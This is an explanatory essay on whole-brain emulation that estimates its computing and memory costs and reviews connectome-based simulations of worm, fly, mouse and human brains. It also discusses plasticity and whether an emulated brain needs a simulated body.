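A real neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body. Voltage differs between branches. When several neighbouring synapses on a branch are active together, ion channels there can produce a local surge in voltage, so the branch responds to a particular combination of inputs before any signal reaches the cell body. A point neuron cannot do this because it has no branches.

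Compartment models divide each neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, and current flows between neighbouring compartments. To keep the voltage nearly uniform within each one, the compartments of a heavily branched neuron may have to be 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain, which raises their estimate to 10^22 FLOP/s at this level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron are probably enough in many situations. Using 10,000 compartments instead of 5 multiplies the computation needed for the neurons by 2,000, and nobody has tested on a whole brain how many are needed.

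In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how complicated one neuron's response is. They sent many patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed compartment model of a large neuron from the rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. These receptors let current through only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already raised, so they make nearby synapses affect one another.

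The experiment is good evidence that a point neuron is a poor substitute for this kind of cell, and it identifies much of the reason. It does not show that the brain needs all that complexity, because the target was a simulation and a living animal may use only a small part of what the cell can do. The figure of five to eight layers measures how hard it is for one family of networks to imitate the cell's response, not the minimum computation needed. The result is partly encouraging for emulation, because the trained network also worked on inputs very different from those in its training. Modellers might therefore be able to replace a neuron's detailed physics with a learned approximation.

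Synapses cost more than neurons, simply because there are so many of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the cost of a human brain in which each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. Each synapse has a supply of transmitter, the chemical it releases, which runs down with use and then recovers. At 10,000 steps per second and about 8 operations per step, one synapse needs 80,000 FLOP/s:

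- neurons: 86×10^9 × 3.45×10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 3×10^17 FLOP/s;
- synapses: 1.7×10^14 × 8×10^4 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s.

The synapses account for about 98% of the total, which remains about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s.

Most of that work is unnecessary. If a synapse receives one spike per second, 9,999 of its 10,000 updates only calculate how it recovers while nothing arrives. An event-driven program calculates the whole recovery at once when the next spike arrives. If each spike takes 100 operations, the synapses need only about 2×10^16 FLOP/s, less than the neurons need. The method is harder to apply to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because their voltages change continuously, and keeping track of a huge number of spikes also takes computation.

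### Why memory is the tighter limit

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected arithmetic to be a more serious problem than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now conclude that memory is the more serious problem for mammal brains, because processors have improved much faster than memory. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data with each other has grown 1.4-fold. Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, had 10 terabytes of memory. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 540 times as much memory but is about 42,000 times as fast.

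This imbalance affects brain models more than most programs, because brain models do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, enough for four ordinary numbers, the brain's 170 trillion synapses fill about 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes). A program that updates every synapse at every step must fetch all of this data 10,000 times per second, and it performs only about half an operation per byte. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 20 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 95% of the time.

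Event-driven programs fetch much less data, but the computer must still store all 2.7 petabytes, because even a synapse that is silent for an hour has a strength. Memory is a problem even for a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one recent chip could do the arithmetic, but the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has 0.288. Splitting the model across many chips provides enough memory, but the chips must then send each other spikes quickly enough to stay synchronized.

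In 2005 Izhikevich ran a simulation with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. He did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses, so his program regenerated the connections from a formula whenever it needed them. This works for an invented brain but would not work for a copy of a person, whose connections result from a particular life and follow no short formula.

### Chemistry and single molecules

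Electrical models simplify or omit the chemistry inside a neuron, but chemical reactions there can store information and change how the cell responds, over periods from less than a millisecond to weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom cite about 200 kinds of molecule involved in plasticity alone. A model that tracks the concentrations of such molecules in every compartment can represent these changes, but not the positions of individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it needs at least 10^25 FLOP/s, several million times El Capitan's speed.

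A copy could plausibly do without most of this detail. Many of the 200 molecules may be parallel ways of carrying out a few basic functions, such as starting a change in a synapse and maintaining it. If so, a few variables per synapse could stand in for the whole network of reactions. The main complication is that a synapse is so small that it may contain only a handful of molecules of a given kind, so their random movements matter and an average concentration can be misleading. Even so, a model might need only the statistics of this noise, not the path of each molecule.

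Molecular dynamics goes further and calculates the motion of individual atoms. It captures how an ion channel opens and what passes through it, and omits little besides quantum effects. But it must advance in extremely short steps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that typical runs cover trillionths or billionths of a second, and that even powerful computers reach only a few millionths. Many channels take thousands of times longer than that to open. The researchers consider it currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

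Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s, based on 10^25 molecules that each require 1,000 operations at each of 10^15 steps per second. The supercomputer El Capitan would need about 2×10^17 years to simulate one second, more than ten million times the age of the universe. Carlsmith cites a much lower estimate of 4×10^29 FLOP/s by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, but even then El Capitan would need about 7,000 years to simulate one second. The simulation would also lack its initial data, because no scanner can record the position of every molecule in a brain.

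Molecular dynamics may still be useful indirectly. Researchers can simulate one ion channel, measure how it behaves and put the result into a simpler model of the neuron.

### Matching what the brain does

Unlike Sandberg and Bostrom, Carlsmith asked how much computing is enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks by any method. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. His central figure is about 14,000 times lower than the computing the five-compartment copy would need.

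One of his methods starts from the brain's mechanisms but keeps only what affects the signals between cells. If a chemical process inside a neuron never changes what the neuron sends to other cells, it cannot affect the person's behaviour. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. Spikes use a lot of energy, and by one estimate an average of 1.8 per second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes.
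3. Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes therefore arrive at synapses every second.
4. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation.

The result is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith raises the upper end to 10^17 to allow for learning, more complicated synapses and the computation that determines when a neuron fires.

Most of the gap between Carlsmith's figure and the five-compartment model comes from the synapses. That model uses 80,000 operations per second for each synapse, even when the synapse is inactive, while Carlsmith's simplest model uses about one. Event-driven methods show that more efficient programming can remove part of this difference. The rest depends on whether a synapse's finer behaviour matters. Carlsmith found that experts often disagree about this because they start from different assumptions. Some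 start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any detail can be left out.

A machine that only has to match the brain's function can also save much more computation by using a different method. A person might take two minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper. Emulating their brain for that long at 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s takes more than 10^21 operations, but an ordinary computer can do the multiplication in one. The emulation has to reproduce everything the brain does in those two minutes, including seeing the paper and holding the pencil.

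Multiplication is a favourable example, because engineers already know a very good method. For other tasks, the brain's own method may be close to the best possible, as the computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith. Carlsmith compares his project to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge can show that a certain number is enough, but not that it is the minimum. His estimate also assumes plenty of memory and does not cover how hard the software would be to create.

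### What the models leave out

Even the five-compartment model omits processes that might be essential. About half of the brain's cells are not neurons, and many of those are glia. Glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through them over seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if the details of these signals matter. The amount of computation would grow much less, because glia signal slowly.

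Neuromodulation raises a similar problem. By 2008 researchers had identified more than 200 neuromodulators, and the number was still growing. Some spread through the fluid between cells and affect synapses not directly connected to their source. Sandberg and Bostrom think modeling all of them is probably crucial, because they are known to affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. Gene expression, in which a cell uses its genes to make proteins, works over minutes or hours and contributes to lasting changes in synapses.

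A computer would not have to update such slow processes often, so the greater difficulty is that researchers do not know the equations for most of them, and a scan may not provide the starting values. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse, but little about which receptors it contains. Researchers may be able to infer some of the missing information. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength.

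An emulation could probably start from the brain's structure without a record of its last electrical activity, which a scan of dead tissue cannot capture. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still themselves. Without that record, though, the copy would probably lose its most recent memories.

To find out which other details matter, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible, then removing one feature at a time and watching for changes in its behaviour. This requires a detailed model that works, and nobody has built one yet, even for the worm's 300 neurons.

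### The problem of plasticity

The largest gap concerns the rules by which activity changes synapses. One widely used rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, makes Hebb's idea more precise. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The change in the synapse's strength w is

Δw = A₊·e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋·e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and so may have helped cause its spike, and weakens if it fires just after. The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be.

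The spike-timing rule takes little computation, but it is incomplete. In real synapses, the change in strength also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. More elaborate models track groups of spikes, the flow of calcium into the cell, or more than 30 interacting substances. Carlsmith notes that experimenters can reliably produce spike-timing-dependent plasticity in tissue in a dish, but that direct evidence for it in living brains is limited. Neurons also grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks, which formulas for changing the strength of existing synapses don't cover.

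Better rules for how synapses change are hard to find because researchers cannot easily watch the changes happen. A connectome shows each brain at only one moment, because making it requires dead tissue. Methods that work in living animals can follow some synapses over time, but they cannot follow every synapse along with the chemistry that changes it.

Mistakes in these learning rules could also do more harm than mistakes in a model of firing. A slightly wrong spike may be lost in the brain's ordinary noise, but a slightly wrong learning rule changes the synapses themselves, and those changes can accumulate. A copy might behave like the original for an hour but develop different habits or lose old memories over several months.

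Researchers could avoid the problem by keeping every synapse at the strength it had when they scanned the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues' cost estimates already leave out long-term plasticity. A copy with fixed synapses would keep the original's old memories and skills, which depend on existing connections. It could also remember the start of a sentence until its end, because continuing neural activity and temporary changes in the supply of transmitter can hold information for a short time. In principle, it could answer questions, move a body and finish a brief task.

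Once that activity died away, however, nothing would remain of the experience. Sandberg and Bostrom expect such a copy to resemble a severely confused person with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. Many people with that condition can still learn new physical skills with practice, because the parts of the brain responsible for them are undamaged, but the copy would not improve at anything however often it practised.

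## What have simulations built from brain wiring reproduced?

Nobody has the fully detailed model that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to simplify one feature at a time. Many researchers instead start simple. They take a map of an animal's wiring, add very basic neurons, and check how much of the real nervous system's activity the model reproduces. This has worked well for a few reflexes in the fruit fly but badly in the worm, although biologists have had the worm's wiring for much longer. The largest models, of mouse and human brains, use the least real wiring data because nobody has mapped those brains.

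### The worm

In 1986 biologists in Cambridge published a wiring map of *C. elegans* after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand. The map covers 302 neurons (300 by some counts), about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Varshney and colleagues cautioned in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) that knowing the wiring was probably necessary to understand a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

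Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the wiring map predicts the way signals travel in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms with two genetic changes, one that let a pulse of light activate any chosen neuron and one that made every neuron glow more brightly when calcium flowed into it, which is a sign of activity. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head.

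A signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so counting the synapses between two neurons is not a fair way to predict how one affects the other. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model of the network. They took the connection strengths from the wiring map and estimated from the genes each neuron uses whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They then activated the same neurons in the model and compared the responses.

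Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But overall, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the same average response for every pair (R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero). When Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, the fit improved but was still poor.

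Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, those responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often within seconds.

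This result may not generalise far. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic changes made them sluggish even when free. Some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing rather than from the map. Drifting molecules may also be less effective over the longer distances in a large brain. However, many directly wired pairs showed no reliable response at all, a finding that does not depend on the model. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, who is trying to build a digital worm brain at MIT, argues that researchers need the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves, as well as the wiring map.

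### The fly: one adjustable number

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a very simple model of its brain has been much more successful. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the connectome of an adult female, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. In place of the input current, their equation has g, the input that the neuron has recently received, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g changes by

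Δg = ± W × (number of synapses between the two neurons)

The sign is positive for excitatory neurons and negative for inhibitory ones. The model classifies them using a separate program's predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. W is the same for every synapse and is the only number Shiu and colleagues fitted. They took the other constants from earlier experiments and models. They set W to 0.275 millivolts so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must be active together to make a resting neuron fire.

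Because all the neurons are identical, any correct prediction about a particular cell must come from its connections and their signs. Shiu and colleagues checked this by shuffling the connection strengths at random. Activating the sugar sensors made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions about feeding. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding movements. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. In a broader test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 caused movement.

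The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, inhibits feeding, though not enough to stop the response to very strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both the inhibition and its limit. Biologists had previously thought these neurons attracted flies to food.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model on grooming without adjusting it first. When they activated touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, the model identified the main types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. Two groups of touch neurons connect to one of these cells, through 103 and 78 synapses. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated the cell, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would activate it. This is apparently because the other group also excites neurons that inhibit the cell. Recordings from flies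 showed the same difference.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most of the 106 neuron types in the light experiment have no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for about 87% of them, compared with the model's 95%. Without that experiment, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted parameter.

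The model also made some errors. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. An inhibitory neuron therefore has no effect in the model unless another input is already driving its targets, and the model wrongly predicted that an inhibitory type called Phantom would not trigger feeding. It also failed to predict the importance of a type called Usnea, which probably works through neuropeptides. The model leaves out gap junctions, internal states such as hunger, and differences in the shapes of neurons, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its exact firing rates to be right. They showed that wiring can explain the path of a signal through two reflex circuits, which is far less than reproducing a fly's whole behaviour.

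In September 2026, after the release of a connectome for a male fly's entire central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing video games and controlling robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Many of these demonstrations added a flexible, trained program on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own connection strengths. Their success may therefore come from the training, which makes it weak evidence about what the wiring can do.

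### The fly's visual system: wiring plus a task

Training can also fill in what a connectome lacks. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit, or column, for each point in its field of view, so they used detailed maps of small regions to build 721 columns. The wiring fixed which neurons connected, how many synapses they shared and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The unknown quantities, such as how quickly each type of cell responds and how strong one synapse is between two given types, came to 734 free parameters, because all cells of the same type shared the same values.

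To find the network's parameters, Lappalainen and colleagues trained it to detect motion in clips from an animated film. They adjusted the parameters until a small additional network could use the model's activity to work out the direction and speed of movement at each point in the picture. The training used no recordings from real neurons, but the model's cells still developed several known properties of their counterparts in the fly. Some responded to brightening and others to darkening, and the types called T4 and T5, which detect motion in living flies, became selective for its direction. The results depended strongly on having the correct signs and connections, which suggests that they did not come from the training alone.

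Compared with Shiu's model, this method lets different cell types behave differently, but it requires researchers to know what the circuit is for. Motion detection was a good choice because biologists had studied it for decades. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

### The mouse: real wiring for a cubic millimetre

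The largest piece of mammalian brain whose wiring has been mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The American consortium MICrONS first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was awake, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cube contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the output fibres of a little over 1,700 neurons.

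The cube is a map and a set of recordings rather than a simulation. Nobody could run it on its own as working cortex, because many of its inputs come from neurons outside it. It is useful mainly because researchers can compare the connections and activity of the same cells.

Simulations of mammalian cortex therefore rely mostly on statistics. In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, of which 52,000 had detailed branches. The team estimated how often each type of cell connects to each other type, then adjusted the connections until firing rates matched recordings. The model also reproduced the cells' preferences for lines at particular angles. But a model can match firing rates even when its connections are wrong. A later study found that this one did not reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the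 cortex until researchers changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempt to build a brain from such statistics was the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. It concentrated on the rat's cortex. Markram's team placed digital neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities and found where the output fibre of one cell passed close to a branch of another. They put synapses at many of these places, then removed enough to match the densities anatomists had measured.

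The project's last major model, released in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, with several compartments in each neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its spontaneous activity resembled a living rat's. It also responded realistically to simulated whisker movements and reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments, though the team had used some of these to calibrate it. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain built this way is realistic only "in the statistical sense". Two neurons that are close together do not necessarily connect, so the method could miss the kind of specific wiring that made the fly model work.

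In 2009 Markram said that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. After an independent review, the project changed its leadership and turned towards databases, brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros, without producing a working simulation of a human brain.

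These projects showed that a larger computer cannot make up for missing measurements. They never had the connectome that an emulation requires, so their results do not prove that emulation is impossible.

### Why neuron count is not fidelity

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers led the work with the Allen Institute, reports almost ten million neurons, close to the real number, and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each simulated neuron has many compartments, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being at rest, with no task to perform. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Anton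 Arkhipov, one of the leaders, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate," and described the simulation as a test of technical feasibility.

A simulation's size can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how detailed each neuron is. In a survey of earlier simulations, *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu et al., 2023) reports that IBM's C2, a much older program, ran 16 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each and needed 33.6 seconds for each simulated second. C2 had more neurons than the Fugaku model and about five times as many synapses, and it ran at nearly the same speed. But C2 modeled each neuron as a single point, whereas the Fugaku model's neurons have branches that can compute.

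Models at human scale have even less real wiring. Tadashi Yamazaki's group, also at the University of Electro-Communications, simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and it ran 578 times slower than real time. The group took the density of each type of cell from anatomical data and connected the cells at random, with a probability that fell with distance. To test the model, the group simulated a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The simulated cerebellum's main output cells fired 50 to 80 times per second, within the range of 20 to 100 that experimenters had measured in various animals. That range is so wide that many differently wired models could fall within it.

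Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses. Their model ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They used one kind of brain scan to estimate the density of neurons in each small block of tissue and another to estimate how strongly the blocks connect. They adjusted the model until its simulated scanner signal resembled a real one from a person looking at pictures. The simulated and real signals had a correlation above 0.98 in the regions that received the input directly, and 0.75 across the cortex. The model's activity also helped predict how people rated the pictures emotionally, with a correlation of about 0.66.

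These are real results about scanner signals, but they are little evidence about individual neurons. Each block is 3 millimetres wide, and about 44,000 of them fit in a human brain. The model therefore has about a billion synapses per block, but the scanner provides only one slowly changing signal for each. An enormous number of different wirings would fit that signal equally well. The model's cortical neurons also have only about 1,000 input synapses each, roughly a tenth of the real average. A newer program, *CerebroSim* (2026), reaches 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. That makes up much of the shortfall in synapse numbers, but the positions and strengths of real human synapses are still unknown.

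| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Comparison with real brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | Connectome | 164 predictions about particular neurons and reflexes |
| Fly visual system (Lappalainen and colleagues) | 45,000 | Connectomes of small regions, repeated | Known responses of particular cell types |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain) | 4.2 million | Inferred from the shapes of cells | Average activity and several laboratory experiments |
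| Human cerebellum (Yamazaki's group) | 68 billion | Random, with rules from anatomy | Firing rates at rest and in one eye reflex |
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | Estimated from brain scans | Scanner signals and ratings of pictures |

The comparisons in this table become less specific as the models get larger. Adding neurons to a model whose wiring is guesswork mostly adds more guesses. Building these large models may still be good preparation for when a connectome exists, because engineers will have solved the problems of memory and communication between chips. But neither human-scale model meets the definition of a minimal brain emulation, because neither has an accurate connectome.

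### Predicting a brain's activity without its wiring

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, presented in 2026, trains a neural network to predict recordings of brain activity rather than reconstructing the brain's wiring. In the first of ten planned series of experiments, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions about what they remember and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI machine locates their brain activity to within about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic sensors track it millisecond by millisecond. The researchers plan to test the network on situations and data it has not seen. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) gives the project's aims as basic neuroscience and, in the longer term, better treatment of brain disorders.

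There is good evidence that networks trained on brain recordings can predict neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that learned from recordings of mouse visual cortex and could predict how neurons there would respond to new videos. Researchers could reuse much of the network for other mice by retraining only its input and output stages. Prediction can require a lot of data, however. Another group trained networks on the neural activity of 284 worms and could predict about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Its results suggest that predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

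A network of this kind is a simulation in the narrow sense, though the Stanford team hopes to get below the resolution of its scanners. The team hypothesises that a model that matches both types of recording and people's behaviour will also reveal finer activity that normally requires electrodes inside the brain to measure. Researchers could test this in patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. But even a correct prediction of finer activity would not identify the synapses that cause it, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons. The project could achieve all its medical aims without producing an emulation.

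### What wiring settles and what it leaves open

Wiring is most useful for ruling out direct effects of one neuron on another. In the fly, only about 0.01% of possible pairs of neurons have a synapse between them, which rules out nearly all possible direct synaptic effects. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this to help measure the "effectome", or how strongly each neuron actually affects the others. Experimenters would activate neurons and record the responses, as Randi's team did in the worm, but would need to examine about 10,000 times fewer possible effects than they would without a connectome. The reduction would be smaller if flies rely on drifting molecules as much as worms do.

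Wiring can also explain what particular cells do, and not only in insects. Researchers studying young zebrafish mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes in position. A very simple model built from one fish's connections correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Like the fly's feeding and grooming circuits, this circuit has a definite job and well-understood inputs and outputs. Nobody has yet made comparable predictions from wiring about planning or what an animal remembers.

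A connectome doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how active each neuron is without any input, how its chemistry changes its responses, or how its synapses change with experience. Researchers could fill these gaps by recording the activity of every neuron and adjusting the model until it matches, but no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half.

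Each recording method has important limits. Calcium imaging can follow about 80% of the neurons in a young zebrafish, which is transparent, but only about once per second, far too slowly to show individual spikes. Voltage sensors are fast enough, and one team has used them to record about a quarter to a third of a zebrafish's brain, but only in one fish so far. In the mouse, researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once, which is between 1% and 2% of the brain. They cannot see individual cells much deeper than about a millimetre because brain tissue scatters light. In people, surgeons have used fine probes to record up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

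For large brains, researchers would have to infer activity from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning the rules for this in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can map the wiring and record the activity of the same animal, and then applying them to mammals. One team has already recorded over 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and has been reconstructing that fish's wiring. But the rules may not carry over to mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. People learn different things, so a rule that predicts how a typical cell behaves might reproduce a typical brain but get an individual's memories wrong.

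## Does a simulated brain need a simulated body?

Shiu's fly model can excite the motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, but it doesn't include the tube itself. A living brain constantly exchanges signals with a body, so an emulation would need a substitute, either a virtual body in a simulated world or a robot. A crude one would probably be enough to keep the brain working. Preserving skills learned with a particular body would take a more accurate model, and preserving moods and drives would take a model of the body's chemistry. Whether thought itself needs a body is a separate question, since a scanned brain would already have spent years in one.

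### Keeping the brain working

Sandberg and Bostrom think a human emulation needs a body and contact with its surroundings to work for long. They cite research from 1966 in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed problems with thinking and perception within a few days. An emulation with no inputs at all would be worse off, because those people could still feel their own breathing.

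The usual reply, which Zanichelli and colleagues make, is that people can lose or replace limbs, organs and even sense organs such as the retina without losing their identity or core memories. The brain also receives its inputs in an orderly layout, with neighbouring patches of skin connected to neighbouring patches of cortex, so engineers would know roughly where to feed in artificial signals. The cases of people who have lost body parts are good evidence that no single limb or sense is indispensable, but weaker evidence about losing everything at once, because a person without legs or sight still has most of a body.

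A simulated brain therefore needs only what Sandberg and Bostrom call an "adequate" body, which gives the brain enough signals of the right kind to function and act. They contrast it with a "convincing" body, which would feel almost the same as the original. Video game software might already provide adequate surroundings for testing. Even convincing surroundings could be inexact, because people often fail to notice a 20% change in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it.

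Simulating a detailed body would also take little computation compared with simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled up a 2005 simulation of 30 arm muscles to the body's roughly 600 muscles and estimated that it would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. The five-compartment brain model needs about 140,000 times as much. If the brain model runs slower than real time, a virtual body can be slowed to match, whereas a robot would have to react to the physical world in real time.

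### Skills that fit one body

People's motor skills depend on the length of their limbs, the distribution of their weight and the strength of their muscles. In a 1994 experiment, Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. The participants' movements were curved at first and straightened with practice. When the researchers removed the force, the movements curved the other way, because the participants' brains were still correcting for it. An emulation in an unfamiliar body would make the same kind of errors whenever it moved.

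Some learned control of the body is in the spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that neurons there learn, and that the circuits for standing and stepping are flexible rather than fixed from birth. A copy of the brain alone would lose whatever the cord had learned. Engineers might attach a generic spinal cord and let the emulation adapt to it, but judging by rehabilitation after injury, this could take months of the emulation's own time, during which its body would be essentially paralysed.

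People who injure their spinal cords do not lose their identity, so the missing skills limit what the copy can do but do not make it a different person. Scanning the cord as well would preserve those skills and add little to the work, because the cord contains about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 6,400 in the brain.

A copied brain could learn to use an unfamiliar body only if its synapses could change. A copy with fixed synapses would need a simulated body that closely matched the original, including the person's proportions, muscles and spinal cord. Researchers can already fit models of muscle and bone to MRI scans of a living person. An accurate match would matter much more for a surgeon than for a programmer, who could deliver work as text.

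### Hormones, gut and heart

The body also affects the brain through the blood, which carries hormones, nutrients, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Nerves carry signals from the heart and gut to the brain. People mostly notice these influences as hunger, thirst or a change of mood. Some researchers conclude that a copied brain with the wrong body chemistry would differ from the original in temperament and drives, even if every synapse were copied correctly.

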